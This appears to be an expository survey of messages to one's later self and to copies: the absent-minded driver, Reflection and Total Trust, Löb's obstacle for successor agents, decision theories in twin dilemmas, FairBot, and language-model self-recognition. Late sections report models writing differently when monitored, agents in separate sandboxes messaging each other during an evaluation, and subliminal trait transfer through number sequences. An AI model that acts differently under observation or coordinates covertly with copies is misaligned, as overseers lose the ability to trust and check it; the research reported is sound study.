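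The speaker found a different solution for each handicap. When the other listener saw only greyscale, the speaker shortened "the yellow jacket with a black hood" to "yellow". When the other listener had blurred vision but could still see colours, the same caption became "a hooded jacket". When the other listener saw only the top-right corner, the speaker described whatever was at the bottom left. A speaker that had learned to use colour words for pictures of clothing also used more of them for ordinary photographs, without further training.

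When Singh and colleagues trained the speaker on ordinary photographs to exclude one listener, it ended up describing a cyclist as "a red and white", and both listeners did far worse than at the start. The reward still rose because performance fell more for the listener with greyscale pictures.

The speaker's task was also easier than a politician's or the agent's. The speaker could see how well both listeners did after every caption, whereas the agent at the whiteboard may never learn what the visitor understood. The listeners also stayed fixed, so neither could learn to infer why someone would describe a jacket only as "yellow".

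More recent work studies machines as both overhearers and writers. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* tested models that handle pictures and text on overhearing human conversations, and they did poorly. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) found that language models adjust their writing to the audience without special training. They wrote longer messages when they had an audience and used a more varied vocabulary when someone was monitoring them. The paper interprets this as a difference between responding to an audience's presence and responding to its judgement, in line with Bell's theory. Part of the difference may be an effect of message length, because the paper measures variety as the number of different words divided by the total number, and longer texts repeat more words.

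## Messages to one's later self

An agent's later self should be its easiest reader because they share a language, handwriting and most habits, but the later self may have forgotten why a message was written. If it finds a note saying "Use the left drill" and can't remember the reason, it can't tell whether that reason still holds after someone repairs the right one. The later self may also want something different. Someone who sets an alarm clock ten minutes fast is trying to get their sleepier self out of bed, but the sleepier self remembers the ten minutes and subtracts them. This is cheap talk between parties with different interests, like Sally's inflated claims about her ability. The later self also has to recognise the note as its own, which is difficult if the landlord has similar handwriting.

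*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) distinguishes the *agent-moment*, an agent at the time of a single decision, from the *agent-over-time*, the collection of agent-moments we group into one identity. One agent-moment trusts another if it would not want to modify the other, given the chance. An agent that trusted its later self completely, and expected it to remember everything relevant, would have no reason to leave it a note.

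### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, imagine a driver sitting in a bar and planning the way home. The first highway exit leads into a disastrous area, which is worth 0. The second leads home, which is worth 4. A driver who takes neither ends up at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look the same, and the driver knows that on reaching one they won't remember whether they have already passed another, so the plan has to be the same for both.

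Always exiting earns 0 and always continuing earns 1. The driver can do better by leaving the choice to chance. If they continue with probability *p* at each exit, they get home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reach the motel with probability *p*². The plan is worth

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

This is greatest when *p* is 2/3, and the best plan earns 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each exit earns 1.25.

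A decision problem has *imperfect recall* if the decision maker at some point loses information they once had. The driver has an extreme form called *absentmindedness*, in which two points on the same journey look alike. Isbell proved in 1957 that randomising can beat every definite plan only when there is absentmindedness. Absentmindedness can also occur without forgetting, as with a driver Piccione and Rubinstein mention who pictures every junction perfectly but cannot work out that this is the 17th.

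Longer journeys make the best plan harder to find. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) shows that finding it amounts to maximising a polynomial, of which 4*p* − 3*p*² is about the simplest example. Polynomial problems can also be turned into planning problems for forgetful agents, so a fast general method for such agents would solve polynomial problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

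### A ribbon on the steering wheel

Piccione and Rubinstein don't allow the driver any external memory aid, so the driver cannot leave a message. Suppose instead that the driver can tie a ribbon to the steering wheel on passing an exit. The driver continues if there is no ribbon and exits if there is one. This plan always gets them home, for a payoff of 4.

Now suppose the ribbon falls off between the exits with probability *e*. Without it, the driver passes the second exit as well and ends up at the motel. The plan is then worth

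4(1 − *e*) + *e* = 4 − 3*e*.

No other plan does better as long as *e* is at most 2/3. If the driver continues with probability *p* whenever there is no ribbon, the plan is worth 4*p* − 3*ep*², which in that case keeps rising until *p* reaches 1. If *e* is above 2/3, the driver should continue with probability 2/(3*e*), which earns 4/(3*e*) on average. When the ribbon always falls off, this equals the original payoff of 4/3. Even with a ribbon that falls off half the time, the driver earns an average of 2.5, nearly twice as much as with none.

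Somebody else's ribbon does more harm than a lost one. If a child has already tied one to the wheel, the driver takes the first exit and gets 0, which is 4 less than with a working ribbon. Losing the ribbon lowers the payoff by only 3. A 10% chance of a lost ribbon therefore reduces the value of the plan to 3.7, and a 10% chance of somebody else's reduces it to 3.6. This gives an agent good reason to sign its notes, so that it can later tell them from other people's.

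The ribbon carries very little information, but enough to act on. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) give a military example in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*. An officer in the field may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but still be able to tell them whether to fire. Similarly, someone who can't memorise a long report may remember what they decided to do about it. But a reader who has only the decision cannot revise it sensibly when circumstances change.

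### Whether to change the plan on the road

Suppose the driver has no ribbon, can't randomise and has decided always to continue. On reaching an exit, they should think it equally likely to be the first or the second, because they will pass both. Exiting is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, while continuing is worth 1. So the driver now wants to exit, although their preferences haven't changed and they always knew they would reach an exit. But a driver who always exits can only be at the first exit, where they should continue.

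Randomising does not remove the conflict. Under the best plan, the driver reaches the second exit 2/3 as often as the first, so at any exit they should think it is the first with probability 0.6. Suppose they can choose a new probability of continuing, *q*, for this exit and any later one. It is worth

0.6 × (4*q* − 3*q*²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3*q*).

The best choice is *q* = 1/3, which is worth 1.8, compared with 1.6 for keeping to 2/3. The only plan the driver would never want to change in this way is to continue with probability 4/9, which is worth only about 1.19 when judged from the bar.

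Grove and Halpern also found it odd that the driver values the journey at 4/3 in the bar but at 1.6 on reaching an exit. The driver would therefore accept 1.5 to call off the journey while in the bar, then refuse the same offer at an exit, despite having learned nothing unexpected.

The probability of 0.6 comes from counting how often the driver would be at each exit over many journeys. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider dividing each journey's probability equally among the exits reached. For a driver who tosses a fair coin, counting gives the first exit a probability of 2/3 and dividing gives it 3/4. The conflict arises with either method, but dividing can also cost the driver money. Suppose a coin toss sends the driver down a road with one exit or a road with two, and the driver passes every exit. At every exit, a driver who divides thinks the two roads are equally likely, so they will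 accept a bet that wins $1.10 on the one-exit road and loses $1 on the other. They accept it twice on the two-exit road, so they lose an average of 45 cents per journey.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, argue that there is no inconsistency, because the driver can decide only what to do at the present exit and must take what they do at the other one as given. If the driver exits there with probability 1/3, exiting here is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 0.6 × (⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1) + 0.4 × 1, which is also 1.6, so the driver has no reason to abandon the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved that an optimal plan always passes this test.

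In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* (1997), Gilboa reaches the same plan by describing the problem differently. He argues that a model should never let two decisions on the same path look identical to one decision maker, so he treats the driver as a pair of agents, either of whom may face the first exit. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) puts this version into a more general framework and proves that it has perfect recall. If the two agents behave alike, the only equilibrium is for each to exit with probability 1/3. But Piccione and Rubinstein point out another equilibrium, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. It yields an average payoff of 2, which no real driver could achieve without knowing which agent they were.

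Halpern lets the driver reconsider only at the first exit, where the original plan is still best. Lipman considers a driver who expects to follow any new plan at later exits too, which again gives an exit probability of 5/9. Piccione and Rubinstein find both this assumption and Aumann's reasonable. They ask what "mysterious psychic process" would convince a driver that a change of mind was a one-off, when the next exit would look the same.

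They also describe the puzzle in terms of a computer program that works out the rational plan at every exit. The driver can accept its answer or replace it with a program that always uses a different probability of continuing. Suppose the original program's answer is 2/3 and the replacement uses 1/3. By the figures above, replacing the program is worth 1.8 and accepting its answer is worth 1.6. But a driver who always replaces the program will do so at the first exit and earn only 1 on average. The figure of 1.8 includes a 40% chance that the driver has already passed the first exit under the old program, which can't happen to a driver who always replaces it there.

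This is a strong reason to stick to the plan, at least for an agent that knows its own practice. Piccione and Rubinstein called commitment to the original plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior", though they had no firm view on how to resolve the conflict. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) recommends that AI systems and teams judge each act by how it changes the payoff expected at the start. One advantage is technical, because an agent that instead judges acts from its current position needs beliefs about situations its plan never leads to, and calculating those can mean dividing by zero.

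The dispute doesn't matter if the ribbon is fairly reliable. Suppose the plan is to continue unless there is a ribbon, and the driver finds none. If they can change only what they do at this exit, they will keep to the plan as long as the ribbon falls off no more than 2/3 of the time. If they can also change what they do later, the limit is 4/9. At or below 4/9, they have no reason to change the plan on either view.

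### Trusting a later self's opinions

The ribbon helps a later self that knows too little. In other cases the later self will know more, and the agent has to decide how far to rely on its opinions. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a demanding principle called *Reflection*, which Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, writes as

Cr₀(*A* | Cr₁(*A*) = *r*) = *r*.

Cr₀ is the agent's degree of belief now, and Cr₁ is its degree of belief at some later time. If the agent learns that tomorrow it will be 80% sure the left drill is sound, it should be 80% sure today. This is the endorsement condition from the discussion of interpreters, with the agent's later self in Bob's place. It implies that Cr₀ equals the average of the values Cr₁ might take, weighted by their probabilities.

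The Reflection principle gives the wrong result for anyone who expects to forget something. In William Talbott's example, you are eating spaghetti and expect to forget this later. You will still remember that you have spaghetti one night in ten, so your degree of belief that you had it tonight will be 10%. Reflection implies that it should be 10% now, while you are eating. The principle also fails for anyone who expects to become irrational. David Christensen imagined a drug called LSQ that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. Under Reflection, anyone who knew they were about to take it should already be 99% sure they could fly.

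Frank Arntzenius described a case in which the later self's memory is accurate. Monks toss a coin to decide whether a traveller goes to Shangri-La through the mountains or by sea. If the traveller goes by sea, the monks replace their memories of the voyage with memories of mountains. A traveller on the mountain road can see where they are, but knows that on arrival they will be only 50% sure they came that way.

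A note in the traveller's pocket would help, provided the monks don't forge notes as well. Suppose the traveller always writes one in the mountains. After a sea voyage, the monks destroy any genuine note and, a quarter of the time, plant a false one about mountains. A traveller who finds a note about mountains should be 80% sure that they came through the mountains.

van Fraassen (1995) observed that most of the critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who knew that the Sirens' song would rob him of his judgement. Ulysses dealt with this by sending a message to other people. He told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him.

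Van Fraassen originally defended Reflection by showing that a bookmaker could make a guaranteed profit from anyone who violated it. For example, someone about to take LSQ might sell a ticket that pays a dollar if they can fly for one cent, then buy it back for 99 cents once the drug has taken effect. Briggs argues that such a loss reveals self-doubt rather than incoherence. Briggs's replacement, Qualified Reflection, applies only to agents who are certain that they will update correctly on true evidence. Since hardly anyone can be certain of this, Briggs also derives a formula implying that an agent who is nearly certain should come close to obeying Reflection.

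These principles are all forward-looking, but the reader of an old note needs a backward-looking one. *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (Spohn 2023) adds one for forgetting and other changes for the worse. If you read "spaghetti" in your diary, it seems right that you should take your earlier opinion over the 10% you would otherwise settle on.

### Total Trust

Reflection can also fail even when the later self is an excellent guide. Suppose the agent has no idea this evening which of two drills is the sound one, and will examine them tomorrow. If the left drill is sound, the agent will end up 90% sure that it is. If the right drill is sound, the agent will end up 80% sure of that. Suppose the agent learns tonight that it will be 90% sure of the left drill. This can happen only if the left drill is sound, so the agent should be certain tonight, not just 90% sure. It cannot make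 the same inference tomorrow, because it will be unsure how confident its evidence should make it.

Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call such a guide *modest*. They propose that deferring to someone means preferring, for any decision, that they make it based on their opinions. The agent defers to its later self in this sense, because its later self will pick the sound drill in either case, while a choice made tonight would be right only half the time.

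Dorst and colleagues prove that an agent passes the test for every possible decision exactly when it satisfies *Total Trust*:

E₀(*X* | E₁(*X*) ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*.

If an agent learns that its later self's estimate of a quantity will be at least *t*, its present estimate should become at least *t*. This condition has to cover all quantities, not just the probabilities of propositions. In one example, an agent trusts a guide in this way about every proposition, yet the guide will accept a particular bet whatever happens, and the agent expects that bet to lose 0.26 on average.

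Total Trust also explains why the spaghetti eater needs a note. Let *X* be 1 if dinner was not spaghetti and 0 if it was. The eater's later estimate of *X* will be 0.9, but while looking at the spaghetti, they should keep their current estimate at about 0 even after learning this. They should not leave a decision that depends on the dinner, such as what to tell a doctor, to a later self with no record of it.

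An agent may trust its later self on some questions and not on others. Dorst and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster, whom people trust about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out old bananas. The essay *Local Trust* illustrates that, on a single question, it can even make sense to leave decisions to someone known to be overconfident.

### Trusting a later self's proofs

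Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a different obstacle in 2013. It affects an agent that acts only when it can prove, from a set of axioms *T*, that the act is safe. Suppose this agent is about to hand over to a successor, which may be its later self or a new program. The successor has the same axioms and follows the same rule, so one would expect the agent to approve of it. The agent might argue as follows:

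1. The successor will do an act only if it has proved from *T* that the act is safe.
2. So if the successor does the act, *T* proves that the act is safe.
3. Whatever *T* proves is true.
4. So if the successor does the act, the act is safe.

The agent can establish the first two steps by reading the successor's code, but step 3 is a problem. Let φ be the statement "this act is safe". The agent needs to prove, from *T*, that if *T* proves φ, then φ is true. By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove this only if it can also prove φ.

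The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose *T* proves that if *T* proves φ, then φ is true. Adding "φ is false" to *T* as an axiom gives a larger theory, which proves that *T* does not prove φ. This amounts to proving its own consistency, because the larger theory is consistent exactly when *T* does not prove φ. By Gödel's theorem, the larger theory must then be inconsistent, so *T* proves φ.

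If the agent could prove step 3 for every act, it could prove that every act was safe, including the disastrous ones. It can still approve a successor by working out everything the successor will do and proving each act safe, but then the successor is useless for problems the agent has not already solved. As Demski and colleagues explain, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted a theory of trust that would work even when the agent cannot predict what its successor will do, a requirement they called the Vingean Principle. The agent can also avoid the obstacle by giving its successor weaker axioms, because a stronger theory can prove that a weaker one is sound. But each successor then has to be weaker than the last, so an agent with a hundred levels to spare can have only a hundred successors in a row.

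Löb's theorem also limits what an agent of this kind can learn from its own notes. Suppose it writes "I have proved φ from *T*" on the whiteboard and erases the proof. In the morning, it believes the note and adds "*T* proves φ" to its axioms. By Löb's theorem, it can derive φ from the enlarged axioms only if it could have proved φ without the note. It would have done better to leave the proof on the board, where its later self could check each line. A mathematician who found such a note from their earlier self would probably believe φ, even without a proof that their axioms are sound.

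### Trust without proof

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski and colleagues use this to study when an agent will want to modify its later self. In their model, a self-modifying act forces the later self to respond to particular observations in particular ways, like a note it cannot ignore. The agents follow *updateless decision theory* (UDT), so they choose the response they would have wanted to commit to before making the observation.

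In one example, an agent presses a red or a green button. The experimenter then erases its memory of this, tells it that this is the second round and asks it to choose again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. The first version of UDT chooses each response separately. If the agent thinks its other self will press green with probability *g*, green is worth 10*g* and red is worth 5(1 − *g*). It therefore presses red whenever *g* is below 1/3, and can end up with the smaller prize. A note recording the first choice would solve the problem, because an agent that reads "I pressed green" would press green again to get the $10.

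A later version of UDT chooses all its responses together, so it presses green both times. Demski and colleagues prove that if such an agent's payoff depends only on how it behaves, it never strictly prefers to modify itself. They don't find this result very satisfying, because the agent makes both choices in a single calculation and neither self has to trust the other.

Demski and colleagues therefore prove a similar result for the first version of UDT, under further assumptions that rule out coordination failures such as the one with the buttons. This agent knows that its later self will follow the same rule, but it doesn't know what that self will choose. Its estimate of how well the later self will do must still be at least as high as it would be if it already knew the choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

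A more realistic theory would have to describe an agent that has not finished thinking. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published *Logical Induction*, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before proving or refuting them. A *logical inductor* treats its probabilities as the prices of bets. It sets them so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

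This leads to a form of self-trust. Suppose the inductor gives each statement in an endless series a probability of only 60% today, but expects to give it more than 80% later. A trader could keep buying at 60 cents and selling at 80. Since no trader can profit from this forever, the gap has to disappear in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the inductor eventually assigns a statement a probability of roughly *p* or more, conditional on its later probability for that statement being above *p*. The bookmaker exploited the LSQ taker with the same kind of trade, but the inductor has no reason to distrust its later probabilities, because they come from more thinking and not from a drug or a lost memory. Löb's theorem does not rule out this self-trust, since the inductor never has to prove that its later beliefs are true.

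The guarantee applies only in the long run, and the inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues consider this a serious problem for UDT, which relies on the agent's initial beliefs. An agent that commits based on arbitrary beliefs may be worse off than one that waits.

They also describe a problem of size. An agent that is still thinking can change its mind without observing anything new, so its plan has to specify what to do for each possible state of its beliefs. But at any time, an inductor has given probabilities to only finitely many statements, and a full description of those probabilities is much longer than any of those statements. The inductor therefore has no probability for the description of its own beliefs. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that deals with this. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few more conditions would allow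 a proof that such an agent does not want to modify itself.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* makes some progress by allowing the agent to misjudge how well its later self will do. If that error is at most ε, self-modification can look better than the alternatives by at most ε. With enough learning, the average error over time tends to zero.

In its main version, this result requires the agent to treat its present and later choices as independent. Without this assumption, an agent may reject a note that is better no matter how its later self responds. Suppose one note is worth 0.9 if the later self responds well and 0.2 if it responds badly, while another is worth 0.8 or 0.1. The first note is better in both cases, but if the agent associates it with a bad response and the second with a good one, it compares 0.2 with 0.8 and writes the second. One alternative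 is to make the agent explore, so that it can find out how its later self responds to each note.

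## When the interpreter is a copy of the sender

An agent's later self shares at least some of the sender's experience. A copy, meaning another running instance of the same decision procedure, may be in a different building and know nothing about the sender's day. But it interprets messages with the same procedure that the sender uses to write them, so the sender also settles how the copy will read when it settles how to write.

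### One bit and two boxes

This example does not come from the literature. A prize lies in one of two boxes, one blue and one red. The sender knows which and can send a single bit, 0 or 1, to a reader who will open one box. The sender and reader have never agreed on a code.

A copy can work out what the bit means by asking which code it would have used as the sender. Suppose the procedure numbers the options in alphabetical order, starting from 0. The sender then sends 0 for blue, and any copy that receives a 0 opens the blue box. A reader who is not a copy is as likely to have the opposite code as the same one. If *r* is the probability that the reader is a copy, the bit succeeds with probability

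*r* + (1 − *r*)/2.

The sender could instead write "The prize is in the blue box", which always works but lowers the payoff by *c*, to 1 − *c*. Sending the bit is better when (1 − *r*)/2 is less than *c*. If *c* is 0.1, the sender needs to be more than 80% sure that the reader is a copy. The same calculation applies to the earlier choice between "blue" and "blue square", with pragmatic readers in place of copies.

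The formula assumes that every copy derives the same rule, but this can fail in two ways. If the rule is "0 means the box on the left" and the copy stands on the far side of the table, the copy opens the wrong box every time, so a stranger would be a better reader. The procedure for deriving the rule may also involve chance. If each copy independently settles on the alphabetical code with probability 0.9 and on the reverse code otherwise, two copies agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The sentence, worth 0.9, is then better even if the reader is certainly a copy.

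Machine learning researchers have studied a harder version of this problem, in which the partners train separately. In the lever game from *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), two strangers each pull one of ten levers. They score 1 if they choose the same one of the first nine, 0.9 if they both choose the tenth, and nothing if they choose different levers. Agents that train with copies of themselves settle on one of the nine, but agents that trained separately will usually have settled on different ones. Separately trained agents should therefore pull the tenth, the only lever that stands out. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) adds that even the best algorithm for partners without shared labels has to break some ties arbitrarily, so the partners would need to agree on a tie-break beforehand. Exact copies already share one because it is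 part of their code.

### Three decision theories

In causal decision theory, sending a 0 has no effect on how the copy interprets bits, so a causal sender needs an opinion about that before it can choose. If it thinks the copy is equally likely to read 0 as either box, both bits are equally good. If it already thinks the copy is more likely to use the alphabetical code, it should use that code, and the copy will understand because it has the same leaning. The causal sender can therefore succeed, but only if it starts with a leaning that the theory doesn't supply.

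In evidential decision theory, using the alphabetical code is evidence that the copy uses it too. Functional decision theory treats the choice as the output of a mathematical function that the copy also computes, so choosing a code means choosing it for both. But the reverse code would work equally well under either theory, so the sender still needs a way to choose between them.

The theories disagree more when only the reader benefits from a message. Suppose two copies work in separate workshops and each knows about a fault in the other's drill. Sending a warning lowers the writer's payoff by 0.1 and raises the reader's by 1. Each agent's payoff is then as follows.

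| | The other writes | The other does not write |
|---|---|---|
| Write | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Do not write | 1 | 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other does, an agent gains 0.1 by not writing, but both are better off if both write.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses the dilemma with larger sums. Two psychological twins in separate rooms get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Twins who follow causal decision theory defect, since neither can affect the other's choice, and get $1,000 each. Twins who follow evidential decision theory cooperate because learning that they had cooperated would be good news. A twin who follows functional decision theory asks how "this very course of reasoning" should conclude. If it concludes in favour of cooperating,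 both twins cooperate, so the twin chooses to cooperate.

The evidential and functional theories differ over which links between agents matter. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo. If both are adding 6288 and 1048, you can learn the answer on one from the other, because both depend on the same sum. If both happen to be pink, painting one green would not change the other's color. Functional theory considers only the first kind of link, which Yudkowsky and Soares call *subjunctive dependence*.

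Suppose that both agents in the workshops write more on warm days. Writing is then evidence of a warm day, and so of a warning from the other agent. The simplest form of evidential theory counts this in favour of writing, but functional theory does not. Some defenders of evidential theory reply that an agent who can feel the warmth already has this evidence, so writing adds nothing to it.

An agent following functional theory has to imagine its decision function giving a different output for the same input, which is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 having a different answer. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a good account of such reasoning the main drawback of their theory, though they point out that people do reason about unproved mathematical claims that may turn out to be contradictions. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) restates the theory as a causal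 theory that chooses rules instead of acts and replaces physical causation with logical causation. This version is tidier, but it would still need something like a formal theory of logical causality, which nobody has.

### Similarity short of identity

Similar agents are usually not exact copies. Let *d* be the amount by which one agent's decision to write a warning raises the probability that the other writes one. Writing then changes the agent's expected payoff by *d* − 0.1, so it should write if *d* is above 0.1. For exact copies, *d* is 1 according to evidential and functional decision theory and 0 according to causal decision theory.

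*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) extends the functional answer to agents whose decisions are 80% correlated. An agent that cooperates should expect the other to cooperate with probability 0.8. If the same correlation holds for defecting, an agent that defects should expect the other to cooperate with probability 0.2. Then *d* is 0.6, and both agents should write their warnings.

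Two agents can agree often even if neither's choice depends on the other's. Two strangers who each write warnings 90% of the time, for unrelated reasons, will do the same thing 82% of the time. Yet *d* is 0, because a different choice by one would not have changed what the other did. An agent that knows only how often the two agree cannot tell this case from the previous one.

*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends the causal answer, arguing that two players, Alice and Sue, should defect when they choose separately, will never face the situation again and know little about how the other makes decisions. A functional decision theorist could accept much of this, since Alice has little reason to think that Sue reasons the same way she does. The argument is less convincing for exact copies, who know a great deal about each other's decision process.

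Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, define equilibrium in terms of the disputed quantity, the probability *b* that the other player would switch strategy if you did. When *b* is 0, this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, and when *b* is 1, the players have to choose the strategy that is best if they all play it. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium once *b* is above 1/2. In the workshops, where a warning takes so little to give, a *b* of 0.1 would be enough. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that a causal theorist who regards the similarity as mere correlation would defect at any value of *b*.

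### How programs recognise one another

An agent that doubts whether its reader is a copy could look for a signal. In 1990 the economist Arthur Robson showed in *Efficiency in evolutionary games* how a signal can help a small group escape from a bad convention. Suppose two people earn 2 each if both use method A, 1 each if both use method B, and nothing if they differ. If everyone else uses B, a lone user of A earns nothing. In the strategy called the *secret handshake*, a mutant gives a signal that doesn't reduce its earnings, uses A with anyone who gives the same signal, and uses B with everyone else. It earns 1 from most people and 2 from its own kind, so it spreads.

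The handshake is safe here because an impostor who gives the signal and then uses B earns nothing from the mutants. In a prisoner's dilemma, an impostor who then defects would do better than an honest mutant, so players need a sign that is harder to fake. For programs, this can be the source code.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues credit Howard and McAfee with each describing a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The program can make this comparison because it can contain a description of its own code. Moshe Tennenholtz later generalized the idea as *program equilibrium*. Each player submits a program that can read the other's code, and the pair is in equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different program.

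In the workshops, two copies of the matching program earn 0.9 each. A player who replaced one of them would receive no warning from the other and could earn at most 0. This is consistent with causal theory, because changing one program causes the other to act differently. The code therefore serves as a message that the other program interprets.

But this interpreter is extremely literal. As *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, adding a comment to one program makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. A programmer could add a list of acceptable variants, but would have to write it in advance. The programs also can't each run the other to see what it does, because the other would then run the first, and neither would finish.

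Barasz and colleagues avoid both problems with FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the other program cooperates with it. It might seem that two FairBots could just as well defect, each for want of a proof about the other. They cooperate, even if different people wrote them in different programming languages:

1. If there is a proof that the first FairBot cooperates, the second will find it and cooperate. The same holds the other way round.
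2. So if there is a proof that both cooperate, both do cooperate.
3. The axioms are strong enough to prove step 2. By Löb's theorem, which stood in the way of trusting a successor's proofs, they can therefore also prove that both cooperate.
4. Each FairBot finds this proof and cooperates.

No program can exploit FairBot as long as the axioms prove only truths, because FairBot never cooperates without a proof that the other program will. However, it also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, even though defecting would earn more. The game theorist Ken Binmore had argued in the 1980s that a rational player must be able to deal with opponents who reason differently and take advantage of their mistakes. Barasz and colleagues' second program, PrudentBot, partly meets this standard. Before cooperating, it also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that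 always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against the program that always cooperates.

The extra proof needs slightly stronger axioms. To show that FairBot defects against a constant defector, PrudentBot must prove that no proof of the defector's cooperation exists, which requires assuming that the original axioms are consistent. Real programs have limited time, but a FairBot that checks only proofs up to some length still cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough.

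These programs can read everything about each other, but the players in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) see only a noisy measure of how different they are. Each player submits a threshold and cooperates if the measured difference is below it. If the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4, the measured difference is 1/4 plus noise. Lowering your threshold lets you defect more often, but it also makes you look different, so the other player defects more often too. In one example, the second effect is larger, and both players always cooperate in equilibrium.

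Defection may be stable even when cooperation is too. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) studies eight programs that may see each other only partly. Mutual defection is an equilibrium at every level of transparency it shows, but wherever full cooperation was also an equilibrium, all the simulated populations evolved towards cooperation.

### Whether language models recognise their own text

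Many people run the same language model at once, so copies are common. These copies sometimes communicate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found that agents in separate sandboxes had written to one another during an evaluation. A model that receives a text may have to judge from the text alone whether a copy wrote it.

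The evidence that models can recognise their own text is mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the early results. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that models could to some extent tell their own text from text by people and other models, and became very good at it after further training. The models that recognised their own text better also tended to prefer it. Tim Davidson and colleagues used different prompts in the same year and found no consistent recognition. The models they tested picked the answer that seemed best, whoever had written it.

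Later work suggests that the result depends on the model's training and on how researchers ask. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes a study by Ackerman and colleagues in which a version of Llama 3 trained for conversation recognised its own text, while the version without that training did poorly. The team could also make the model claim or deny having written something by adjusting a pattern in its internal activity. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models had to answer yes or no to whether they had written a text. Most scored below the 90% baseline, and they rarely said yes.

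A model can also respond differently to its own text without saying that it wrote it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that models were less uncertain about what to write next after reading their own text than after reading another model's, even when all the models were writing as pirates. They need not remember writing the text. *AwarenessBench* (2026), which includes 600 questions on self-recognition, describes this ability as attributing authorship from statistical regularities rather than from recall. A model could therefore mistake a good imitation for its own work.

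### What passes between similar models

Similar models understand each other's hints better. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, tested 276 pairings of 23 models, including each model with itself. One model chose a secret word and gave a one-word hint, and the other guessed the word from the hint and its first letter. Potter and colleagues also measured how similarly the two models represented the same texts internally. Their statistical model predicts about 66% more correct guesses for the most similar pair than for the least similar.

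Across the four cooperative games, this internal similarity mattered more than whether the two models were identical or came from the same family. A shared name can be a poor guide to similarity, since the least similar pair was two sizes of Gemma 3. However, similar pairs produced less varied ideas when they brainstormed together.

A text can also affect models closely related to the one that wrote it, in ways its contents do not suggest. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called *subliminal learning*, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the design, in which researchers told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and then trained a "student" model on those numbers. The numbers contained no reference to cats, but the student sometimes acquired the obsession and gave answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"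 Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passed only between models with a shared origin.

As its title indicates, the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a low-compute training method that adjusts a small set of added weights, so the effect may not occur with other methods. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that related traits transfer in clusters, so a student may also pick up traits that resemble the teacher's. The numbers are not a message in the sense used here, because the teacher did not choose them for their effect on a reader. In that respect they are closer to the deer's limp, but only a model related to the teacher can pick up the trait from them.

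### Models that must choose alike

The closest test of the two-box example is a matching game. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a positive number. Some were free to give any valid answer, some had to match another participant of the same kind, and some had to differ. Each model played against independent copies of itself. The table shows how often two answers agreed.

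| | No incentive | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Copies of a model | 58% | 72% | 27% |

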